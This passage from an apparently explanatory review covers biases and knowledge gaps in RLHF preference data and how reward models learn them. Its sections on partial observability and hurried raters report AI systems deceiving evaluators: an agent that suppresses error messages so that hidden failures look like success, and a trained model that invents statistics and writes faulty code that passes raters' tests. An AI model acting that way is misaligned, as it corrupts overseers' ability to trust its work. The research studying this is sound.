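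The reward models did more than copy these patterns. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with human choices. Perhaps the better answers in the training data happened to contain more jargon, and the reward models learned to reward the jargon itself. In that case, a reward model can have a systematic bias that few of its raters share.

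### Confident and positive wording

Reward models also penalise hedging. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on knowledge and reasoning questions, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers without changing their content. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. All five also significantly preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, whereas a developer who wants honest uncertainty would prefer the hedged one.

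A 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, described in *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), provides related evidence, though it doesn't concern preference labels. Users read a language model's answers to their searches. When the model hedged in the first person, users got more answers right themselves, but they were less confident in what it told them and less inclined to act on it. A rater who judged answers by that confidence would score the hedged ones lower, even though the hedging had helped users.

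In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined how a small open reward model scored tone before and after training on about 160,000 human comparisons. They used a language model to label features of each text, then estimated how many points each feature added to the score. Training raised the effect of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 points and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. Training on the human labels therefore seems to have reduced, but not removed, the model's existing preference for eloquence. Rewriting texts in a more positive tone made the trained reward model more likely to disagree with the human choice.

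### How much of a preference is bias?

Longer answers are sometimes better. Someone who asks how to cool, freeze and reheat rice safely needs more than two sentences. A preference for longer answers is a bias only to the extent that the target standard doesn't support it.

Suppose raters choose the longer of two answers 70% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85. If the same raters had checked every fact and followed the instructions carefully, they would have chosen it 60% of the time, a gap of 0.41. The bias is the difference between the two gaps, 0.44. A developer who removes the entire effect of length also removes the 0.41 that the longer answer would have received from careful rating.

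Some recent reward models seem to have been overcorrected for length bias. Fein and colleagues gave each model a correct solution to a school mathematics problem, a wrong solution of similar length, and a padded version of the correct solution that was nearly three times as long. An older model rewarded padding. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to reduce the preference for longer answers, were more likely to rank the wrong solution above the correct one when the correct one was padded. Preferring the shorter of two correct solutions is reasonable, but brevity should not make a wrong solution rank above a correct one.

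How much of a preference for longer answers counts as bias can depend on the question. Extra detail may help in an answer about food safety but add nothing to an answer about whether a shop is open. A single adjustment for length will then remove too much of the preference in the first case and too little in the second.

### Strain that many raters share

Raters' passing moods usually add noise to labels, but if many raters are under the same strain, their moods could shift the labels in one direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that stressful working conditions may produce such a shift.

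In this model, the reward model learns from an average over the raters' states of mind. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one is warmer. Rested raters split evenly, while strained raters choose the warm answer 70% of the time. If strained raters supply 30% of the labels, the warm answer wins 56% of the votes. If the model being trained initially gave the two answers equally often, training at β = 5 would make it give the warm one 77% of the time. If moods instead varied independently and favoured warm and brisk answers equally, they would act like random noise, and more labels would average them out.

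A lasting shift in raters' moods biases their labels even if the moods are independent of each other. If the raters also share conditions, their labels contain less information than the same number of independent labels. Checks for disagreement between raters won't catch the bias if strained raters agree with each other.

This is still a hypothesis without data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate content or label harmful material, and much less from people who compare answers. Public preference datasets often have timestamps but rarely record workload, breaks or what a rater saw earlier in the day. Even if strain changes people's choices, it may not favour a feature that a policy can easily produce.

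### Correcting the reward model

One remedy is to train the reward model on counterfactual pairs, in which one answer has been rewritten to exaggerate a feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues started with pairs in which neither answer showed a particular bias, and had a language model add it to the rejected answer. The preferred answer stayed the same. After 500 to 1,000 such examples per feature, the reward model had seen the feature lose more often, which weakened its link with winning. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

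| Feature | How often reward models favoured it | How often they disagreed with the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Agreement with the user | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

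The method clearly helped with vagueness and jargon. The reward models also favoured longer answers less, but it is uncertain whether this brought them closer to human judgement. Before the correction, they favoured lists about as often as people did and agreement with the user less often, so reducing these preferences may have overcorrected. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy with the corrected models, so the effect on a policy's answers is unknown.

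Fein and colleagues instead edit the reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing an answer. They average the activations separately for padded and concise answers, and treat the difference as a direction that represents length. Removing that component narrowed the score gap between padded and concise solutions without making the model worse at recognising concise correct ones. The same method reduced the penalty for hedging. It worked less well for sycophancy and for a preference for particular language models' writing styles, neither of which a single direction seems to capture.

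### Penalties, and biases that move elsewhere

A developer can also subtract a penalty from the reward. For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a prompt with a false belief:

penalty = (1/β) × ln(M1 / M0), or zero if M1 is below M0

If every agreeing answer scores 0.41 more than each correction, the penalty is exactly 0.41. Among policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, the one trained with this penalty is the closest, in KL divergence, to what ordinary training would have produced. The penalty doesn't remove sycophancy that the starting model already had.

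The penalty requires a way to detect agreement with false beliefs. Users often only hint at their beliefs, and a policy could learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their version, but they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

Length penalties are simpler because length is easy to measure, but they can have side effects. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for 600 steps with a penalty for each token (a short piece of text). The answers became shorter but also more confident, and accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions, though not on multiple-choice questions. Without the penalty, the same training changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

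Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimisation pressure shifting from length to confidence once the policy could no longer gain reward from length. A simpler explanation may be that caveats and reasoning take up words, so a policy that must be brief drops them. Either way, a developer who measured only length would have concluded that the penalty had worked.

They also prove that scoring a reward model on a fixed set of answers can't reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or does harm. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set, because the trained policy will write different answers. None of the 30 published remedies they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out moving the bias elsewhere or doing harm.

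### Changing the instructions to raters

A developer can try to reduce the bias at its source by telling raters to ignore length unless the extra text answers the question, or to check a user's claim before rewarding agreement with it. Clearer instructions also make it easier to identify wrong labels. But raters have to follow them very closely, because even a small remaining bias can have a large effect. If new instructions cut the preference for padding from 60% to 52%, the share of padded responses still rises from 50% to 60% at β = 5 and to 69% at β = 10.

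The emergency change to GPT-4o's system prompt gave the model an instruction but did not change its learned reward. OpenAI said the change quickly mitigated much of the harm, but the company still went back to the earlier model.

### A bias has to be named first

All these remedies require someone to name the bias first. Researchers have to choose which feature a counterfactual pair exaggerates, measure the feature a penalty targets, or tell raters what to disregard. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses a list of features that includes paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words copied from the question. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models on seven superficial features, including length, assertiveness and appeals to authority, and on pairs where people preferred the shorter or plainer answer. Such lists keep growing. Fein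 and colleagues found two more biases, one towards answers in certain positions and one towards certain models' styles.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on answers from at least two policies, after training or best-of-N selection, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. These tests would reveal a bias that had moved to length, confidence or sycophancy. If it had moved to a feature nobody measured, the developer might notice only that the answers had become less accurate or less useful.

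## Gaps in rater knowledge

A rater who isn't swayed by headings or flattery will still choose the wrong answer about storing rice if they don't know that the storage figure in it is wrong. Correcting the reward model for style doesn't fix this kind of labeling error.

Raters can lack knowledge in at least four ways. They may be missing a fact or a skill, such as how long cooked rice keeps or how to read Python. They may be unable to see the evidence, for example when an answer includes a claim that the model looked up a figure and the rating form doesn't show whether it did. They may be able to see the evidence but have only three minutes to read it. Or they may be wrong about the model, and reward an exact figure because they assume the model's figures are usually right. These gaps need different remedies. A food scientist would know how long the rice keeps, but could not tell any better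 than other raters whether the model had looked it up.

### Telling ignorance from bias

Researchers can test for a knowledge gap by giving the rater the missing information and asking again. If a rater who chose the long answer switches to the short one after seeing a table of storage times, ignorance caused the original label. If they don't switch, they may have a bias or a considered preference for detail.

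The test needs a comparison group because some raters change their answer when asked again. If 45 of 100 raters who chose the long answer switch after seeing the table, and 10 of another 100 switch when asked again without it, the missing figure accounts for about 35 of the first 100 labels. Giving raters the table is also safer than telling them the answer is wrong, which would reveal the choice the researcher expects.

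If a rater changes a label after learning the correct fact, ignorance caused the original label, but the rater may also have a bias. Someone who trusted a wrong figure because it sounded precise will probably trust the next precise-sounding figure too.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that comes close to this test. In it, 200 people used a chatbot to shop for a product that had to meet a requirement, such as 8K resolution. They couldn't see the relevant features, so they had to rely on what the chatbot told them. They rated the chatbot out of five after deciding whether to buy, and again after the buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement.

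When people rated the same conversations a second time, the average rating for a chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell from 3.74 to 2.65. For a chatbot trained on feedback that took the outcome into account, the average was 3.69 the first time and 3.71 the second, so people did not simply become harsher. Annoyance at a bad purchase may explain part of the first chatbot's drop, but most of it probably came from learning that its advice had been wrong.

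### Guesses and cues

The effect of ignorance on the policy depends on what raters do when they don't know the answer. Suppose 40% of raters know how long rice keeps, and two answers differ only in their storage figure. If the other 60% guess at random, the correct answer wins 70% of the votes, which gives a reward gap of 0.85. The guessing weakens the reward for accuracy, as random label flips do, but it doesn't let a wrong answer gain from better wording.

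Now suppose the uninformed 60% choose whichever answer cites a source, and guess only when both or neither do. Raters who know the storage time ignore citations and split evenly between equally accurate answers. If two answers are equally accurate and only one has a citation, it gets 80% of the votes, a gap of 1.39. Getting the figure right still produces a gap of only 0.85 when both answers have citations, so a citation has a larger effect than accuracy.

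A wrong answer with a citation also beats a correct answer without one by 60 votes to 40. If the starting model gives these two answers equally often and no others, training at β = 5 raises the share of the wrong one to 88%. The raters know as much as they did when they guessed, but their errors now favor answers with citations, and the policy can exploit that.

Fluent prose and exact figures can serve as cues in the same way, and some of the style biases described earlier may start like this.

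In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for such cues in real users' votes. Visitors to their website asked a question, read answers from two anonymous models that could search the web, and voted for the answer they preferred. The researchers collected about 12,000 votes in seven weeks, then added features of the answers to a Bradley-Terry model to see which were associated with winning. Longer answers tended to win (coefficient 0.33), as did answers with more citations (0.21).

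For about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. On this scale, a one-unit lead in either turns an even contest into roughly 57–43. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. We would expect supporting and irrelevant citations to have similar coefficients if many users notice citations but don't open them.

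Miroyan and colleagues stress that their evidence is only correlational. Answers with many citations may be better in ways the analysis didn't measure, and the language model may have marked useful background as irrelevant. Nobody told users which citations were irrelevant and had them vote again, so the study doesn't show how many votes ignorance changed. The votes still carried some information, because in a check of 100 comparisons, experts agreed with users 68% of the time when ties were left out, compared with the 50% expected from chance.

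These voters were also users with their own questions, not paid raters. The result is still relevant to reward models, because NVIDIA trained its reward model partly on votes from Arena, the site that hosted this experiment.

### Evidence the rater can't see

In 2017, people who judged videos of a simulated robot hand thought it was grasping a ball when it only appeared to be. This is an early case of missing evidence. The raters knew what a grasp looks like and would have corrected their labels if they had seen the hand from the side.

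*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mathematically analyses the effects of training when raters see only part of what happened.

1. The policy does something that has a certain true value to the rater.
2. The rater sees only a partial record, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what probably happened.
3. The rater compares two records by their expected value under that belief, and chooses between them as the Bradley-Terry formula describes.
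4. With enough comparisons, the reward model learns this apparent value instead of the true one.

The two values differ by the rater's error:

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Overestimation is how much the rater overrates what happened, and underestimation is how much they underrate it. In any single case, at least one of them is zero. The equation also holds for averages over everything a policy does.

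Training maximises apparent value, so if the resulting policy has a lower true value than the best possible policy, its apparent value must still be at least as high. The equation then implies that raters overestimate the trained policy more than the best one, underestimate it less, or both.

Lang and colleagues call the first outcome **deceptive inflation**, in which the policy scores at least as well as the alternative but raters overestimate it more. In the second, **overjustification**, the policy does things mainly to make a good impression, which reduces underestimation but lowers its true value.

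One of their examples shows both. An AI agent has installed some drivers on a user's computer and can either stop or try to install a second program. The rater sees only the log. Stopping loses no points, and a failed attempt that leaves an error message loses 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, which makes the log of a failed attempt identical to the log of stopping. Suppose a hidden failure loses 10 points, because nobody knows to fix it.

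Suppose a rater who sees no mention of the second program thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure. A silent log then lowers the rater's estimate of the outcome's value by 2 points, compared with 5 for an error message. If the installation is worth attempting, training favours attempting it with the error messages suppressed. This is deceptive inflation, because each hidden failure looks 8 points better to the rater than it is.

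A more suspicious rater creates a different problem. At an 80% suspicion of hidden failure, the rater counts a silent log as a loss of 8 points, so the agent no longer gains by suppressing errors. But an honest agent that stops after the drivers also leaves a silent log. Training therefore pushes the agent to attempt the installation openly, even when it is so likely to fail that stopping is best, because a visible failure looks better to the rater than silence. This is called overjustification. With these point values, training switches from encouraging error suppression to encouraging overjustification at a suspicion of 50%.

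The result is a theorem about an idealised rater, and Lang and colleagues trained no language model to test it. They assume unlimited comparisons and raters who choose consistently with their beliefs, and they consider both assumptions optimistic. They also note that raters who knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly would make no error on average, because they could work out how often it hides failures. Partial evidence therefore misleads raters in part because they don't know how the policy tends to behave.

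A developer who knows what raters believe when they see each log can sometimes infer the true values, and small mistakes about those beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. But in the installation example, a successful attempt leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The developer can learn only an average value for the two kinds of success from the raters' choices, and so might still infer that suppressing errors is good.

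### Wrong beliefs about the model

Raters may also misjudge what the trained model will be able to do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* tests how much this matters by simulating an agent on a grid with two cliff squares. The agent moves at random some fraction of the time, and simulated raters compare its routes based on an estimate of that fraction, which may be wrong.

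When the agent moved at random half the time, raters who knew this produced a policy with an average return of −7.36. Raters who assumed the agent had perfect control produced −8.45, because their choices taught it to walk near the cliff, where it often fell off. When the agent never moved at random, raters who assumed it did so half the time also lowered the return, from 7.92 to 3.47. But when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, raters who assumed perfect control produced a higher return than raters who knew the true rate (3.11 against 1.47).

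The researchers then checked whether real people's choices depend on such beliefs. Participants compared pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car, one with faster driving and one with more cautious driving. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. The analysis included 46 people from each group and used only the answers they gave with extreme confidence.

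People who watched a video of the car crashing chose cautious driving more often than people who watched it drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who watched no video. The study shows that a short demonstration can shift preferences, but not that ordinary raters hold badly wrong beliefs. It used driving videos, so the size of any effect on choices between written answers is unknown.

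The researchers recommend telling raters about a model's known limits, or showing them its current behaviour between rounds of labelling. They warn that the examples must be representative, because showing only successes would steer the labels. For the rice question, a rater might see ten storage figures from the model with the correct value beside each. If four of the model's figures are wrong, the rater has a reason to stop rewarding exact figures.

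### Raters short of time

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read, but raters had only three minutes. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests for it.

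The researchers hired 35 people with experience in reading and question answering, and 10 students who knew Python. The raters judged answers from before and after training to 250 questions per task, without knowing which were which. People who had no time limit had established the correct answers about the passages, and a full set of tests determined whether a program was right.

None of these raters supplied the training reward. For the passages, it came from one of two reward models, one trained on human judgements of arguments about such passages and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they built a simulated rater that accepted any program that passed the two simplest tests. Its verdicts correlated with human verdicts almost as well as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.59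 against 0.63).

| Task and training reward | Raters' errors before training | Raters' errors after training | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, simulated rater | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

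Raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's answers after training, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. Raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, whereas guessing between two options would give an error rate of 50%. Noise alone wouldn't make raters do worse than chance, so something in the answers is leading them to the wrong choice.

The researchers report that the trained model invented statistics that raters found convincing, picked out passages that supported the wrong option, and kept its arguments consistent where the untrained model had contradicted itself. Its faulty programs were harder to read, so raters relied on running tests, and some passed every test the raters wrote. The raters didn't try less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the passages and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on earlier ones (558 seconds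 against 540).

When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for correct answers, its accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This supports their view that the flawed reward caused the problem.

### A dispute about the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and argue that the training setup exaggerated the effect. The reward models for the passage task never saw the passage, so they could reward a plausible argument but couldn't check whether it was right. The policy saw only the start of each passage. According to a check with GPT-4o, the missing text made the question unanswerable in 86–88% of cases. In those cases, the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly and could only become more persuasive. In the programming task, the setup truncated about a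 third of the problem descriptions.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the passage task with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched to a newer Llama model that could take longer inputs, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the new model and prompts but withheld the passage again, accuracy barely rose above chance, although it no longer fell as the reward increased.

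In a reply that Chandna and colleagues published with their critique, the original researchers say the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They withheld the passage to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long source, and point out that training software commonly cuts off long inputs. They still consider the misleading behaviour unintended, since the training included no instruction to mislead.

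The critique substantially weakens the claim that ordinary preference training makes models misleading, because a developer would normally let the policy read the passage it has to answer questions about. But the critique's experiment didn't repeat the human study, and it didn't cover the task-specific reward model or programming. The critique also accepts that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

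The two experiments give fairly consistent evidence about knowledge gaps. Training produced persuasive answers without the passage and accurate ones with it. Chandna and colleagues restored the text to both the policy and the reward model, so their result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each. Training with the passage visible only to the policy would be closer to the situation of a hurried rater judging a capable model.

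### Experts and more time

Experts can judge an answer by what they know instead of relying on cues. If all the raters in the citation example knew how long rice keeps, they would give no credit for a citation and would all vote against the wrong figure. However, experts cost more, and they still need access to the evidence. For example, a software engineer who reads only the log can't see an error that the agent suppressed.

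Giving raters more time can be worthwhile even when hurried raters just guess. Suppose hurry makes 40% of labels wrong at random, and careful reading reduces this to 10%. One careful label then provides as much information about a close pair as 16 hurried ones. Even if careful reading takes five times as long, it yields more information per hour. This calculation doesn't apply when hurried raters rely on a cue instead of guessing.

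### Tools, critiques and debate

Tools can make checking faster. Programs that compare quotations with the source already exist, and in their prompts Chandna and colleagues described one that marks a quotation as verified only if it matches the passage exactly. Exact matching exposes invented quotations, but not accurate ones chosen to mislead. A tool for web answers could check for the rater whether a cited page supports the claim, as the language model did in *Search Arena*. But tools don't guarantee good judgement. The programming raters in Wen and colleagues' study could run the code, yet they misjudged almost half of the trained model's programs.

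In a critique, a second model points out possible faults in an answer. In a debate, two models argue for different answers and the rater decides between them. Both can help a rater who is short of time, because checking one suspicious sentence is quicker than reading a whole passage, but only if the rater is able to check the objection. A rater who can't may rely on the critique's confident tone as another cue to the answer's quality.

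Wen and colleagues note that most research on critiques, debate and similar aids hadn't tested them on subtle, misleading errors. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses feedback from AI models, so the benefit stated in its title may not carry over to human raters.

Another possibility is to detect misleading answers from the model's internal activations, but an early attempt failed. Wen and colleagues used a probe, a small classifier that reads these activations. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the models in their study.

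### Rating after the outcome

A developer can sometimes wait to collect a rating until the rater knows the outcome. Liang and colleagues built a training method on this idea. After a simulated customer talks to a shopping chatbot and decides what to buy, a simulated judge learns whether the product meets the customer's requirement, then chooses the better of two conversations. A language model played both roles, so the training labels did not come from people.

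Training on immediate judgements made the simulated customers more satisfied but their purchases worse. In one example, the chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution. Training on delayed judgements, made after the outcome, improved both. In the human study, people regretted 64% of their purchases when advised by the chatbot trained on immediate judgements, compared with 23% when advised by the one trained on delayed judgements.

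The simulated outcomes don't have to be perfectly accurate to remove the chatbot's gain from raising false hopes, as long as its answer can influence them only through what the customer decides to do. For example, a chatbot that exaggerates a television's resolution can change what the customer expects, but it can't change the resolution of the television that arrives.

The method suits choices with quick, definite results. The consequences of career advice may take years to appear, and simulating them requires much stronger assumptions than looking up a television's specifications. Outcomes also depend partly on luck. Someone may follow bad advice about rice and stay well, so a single outcome can produce a wrong label even when the rater knows everything that happened.

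### Allowing raters to abstain

A developer can also let raters say they can't tell. If the uninformed 60% in the citation example abstained, only people who knew the storage time would vote, and the citation would no longer affect the result. The developer would lose more than half of the labels, but the rest would favor the correct figure.

Abstaining works only if raters recognise what they don't know. In Wen and colleagues' study, raters who judged arguments about the passages marked more wrong answers as correct with 100% confidence after the model was trained, and they would presumably not have abstained. An option to abstain therefore helps most when raters notice a gap in their knowledge, such as when a question is in a field they have never studied, and least when an answer has persuaded them that they understand it.

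## Reasonable disagreement

More knowledge doesn't settle a reasonable disagreement. A cook planning meals for the week and a cook with a single leftover portion may both know how long rice keeps and still want different answers to a question about storing it.

Such disagreements have at least three sources. People have different tastes and values, as the two cooks do. They may also read an unclear request differently. If a user tells a model to pretend to be a database server, one rater may expect a description of the server and another a command prompt. Finally, professionals may work from different frameworks. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated the same answers differently because they put different weight on safety, engagement and culture.

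Clarifying a request can resolve disagreement about what it means, but not differences in taste. Kraus and Kroll argue that in tasks such as identifying sexist language, raters must draw on their own beliefs and experience, so their differences are informative.

Inconsistent raters can still add noise to such tasks. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. Removing raters at random would presumably have changed some verdicts too, so inconsistency may not explain all of these changes.

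### What raters disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines two datasets that kept each rater's individual label. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, with four raters for each pair. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each answer for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The paper counts a pair as divided if raters preferred different answers and at least one of them felt strongly. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided.

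They read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and identified ten causes of disagreement, which they grouped into four classes. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100:

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | The answers fit different readings of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
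| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Whether the model is able to do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False claims, broken output and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that style or an unclear task influenced more than 75% of the disagreements, and that most disagreements reflect raters' individual preferences rather than mistakes.

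The evidence for that conclusion is suggestive but indirect, because the researchers inferred the causes from the answers and did not ask the raters for their reasons. When three of the researchers classified the same 50 new pairs from each dataset, their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A disagreement over length could reflect a sincere difference in taste, or one rater could have used length as a cue because they couldn't check the content.

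### The same votes from a split and from a bias

Suppose 100 raters compare the short and long answers about rice, and 60 choose the long one. All 100 may have judged well, if 60 wanted the detail and 40 wanted a two-sentence answer. Or all 100 may have wanted a two-sentence answer, and the headings misled 60 of them. Either way, the reward model receives 60 votes to 40 and fits the same score difference of 0.41. If the starting model writes long answers half the time, training at β = 5 raises their share to 88%, as it did for padding.

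If the headings misled the raters, training has amplified an error, but if the raters judged well, it has mostly stopped serving a legitimate minority. The developer can't tell from the votes which of these happened, because choices alone don't reveal what people value. The developer can judge whether a preference for the long answer is a mistake only by using the target standard.

Amplifying the raters' majority preference may even be the right choice. Suppose users also prefer long answers 60–40, both groups feel equally strongly, and the model can't tell who wants what. If it gives long answers 60% of the time, 52% of users get the style they want. That rises to about 58% if it gives them 88% of the time, and to 60% if it always does. Amplification therefore suits a developer who wants to please as many users as possible with a single policy, but not one who wants both styles to remain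 available or who thinks the minority has more to lose.

Reward models score pairs that divide raters much like pairs on which raters agree. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined labels to predict helpfulness on the five-point scale. When raters agreed on the better answer, it scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average. When raters strongly preferred opposite answers, the gap was 1.34 points, well above the 0.86 for pairs that most raters called a tie. A judge model also treated divided and agreed pairs alike, picking a winner in 73.8% of the divided MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of those on which raters agreed.

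### What pooled labels compute

With only two answers, pooling labels favours whichever one most raters prefer. With three or more, it may not.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but that the reward model doesn't see. The rater's identity is one example. They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, named after a voting rule:

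Borda count of an answer = its average chance of beating each of the other answers

The proof assumes unlimited labels, a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score, and equally frequent comparisons of every pair.

Suppose 100 raters compare three answers about rice: a short one, a page with storage times, and the same page without them. Sixty rank the short answer first, the page with times second, and the page without them last. The other 40 rank the page with times first and the short answer last.

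| Answer | Wins against the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 60% and 60% | 60% |
| Page with storage times | 40% and 100% | 70% |
| Page without storage times | 40% and 0% | 20% |

Sixty raters rank the short answer first, and it beats each of the other two responses head to head, but the page with times has the highest Borda count. Its fitted reward is about 0.31 higher than the short answer's. If the starting model gives all three equally often, training at β = 5 raises the page's share to 82%.

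The short answer would have won if the comparisons had left out the third answer, the page without storage times. Nobody likes that page best, but including it changes what the policy learns to write. In a real dataset, the alternatives an answer is compared with are whatever the models happened to produce.

The result isn't necessarily unfair, since nobody ranked the page with times last. But the developer may not have realised that training would produce the compromise rather than the majority's favourite. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the general point that every method of learning from preferences contains a rule for making collective decisions.

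Pooling can also favour a majority that cares little over a minority that cares a lot. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If the information is worth 10 points to each of the 20% who need it and −1 point to each of the others, including it gains 1.2 points per user on average. But users would vote 80–20 to leave it out.

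Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons of this kind can't always show which answer has the highest average value. Pooling users' choices does rank answers correctly when users' departures from the average follow the same pattern for every answer. That is plausible when the departures come from passing moods, but not when they come from a grant that matters only to some students.

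The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 raters who favour the short rice answer claimed to like the page with storage times least, that page's Borda count would fall to 40% and the short answer would win. To do this, they would have to know which answers were competing, and ordinary raters seldom do.

### How much average value pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much users can lose when a developer trains on pooled choices:

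distortion = best achievable average value / average value under the trained policy

A method's distortion is the worst such ratio over all possible populations of users, so a distortion of 2 means that users could end up with half the value they could have had. Each user gives every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Gölz and colleagues use β for how reliably those choices follow the user's values, but we use s to avoid confusion with optimisation pressure. At s = 5, a user who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 99.3% of the time.

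If each user supplies a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(s/2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

This is about 1.08 at s = 1 and 2.5 at s = 5. The loss arises because a choice is weak evidence of how strongly someone feels. Suppose s = 5 and about 20% of users value one answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80% value that answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The minority votes for its favourite almost every time, while the majority votes against it only 62% of the time, so every comparison splits 50–50. The votes therefore don't show that the minority's favourite has an average value of 0.20 and the others only 0.08.

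RLHF can do worse than this minimum. Without a limit on how far the policy can move from its starting model, RLHF's distortion at s = 5 is above 2.5 and at most 6.4. With such a limit, the worst case grows exponentially with s. The reward model fits the most frequent comparisons best, so it can misjudge two answers that raters rarely compared directly, and the limit can largely confine the policy to those two. DPO has the same distortion in this analysis.

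Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum. It looks for the mix of answers that no other mix beats in head-to-head votes, instead of giving each answer a score. In the rice example, it would choose the short answer, which beats each of the other two.

These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues did not measure how much value real users lose. The loss may be small if people who prefer one answer would also be happy with the other. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge answers written by language models. For each of 107 prompts, mostly on cultural or political matters, three of these people said whether each of three answers was acceptable. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three people.

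Chua and colleagues argue that choosing a single winner discards valid answers, and that making people choose can create a false consensus. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined other territories to form Malaysia.

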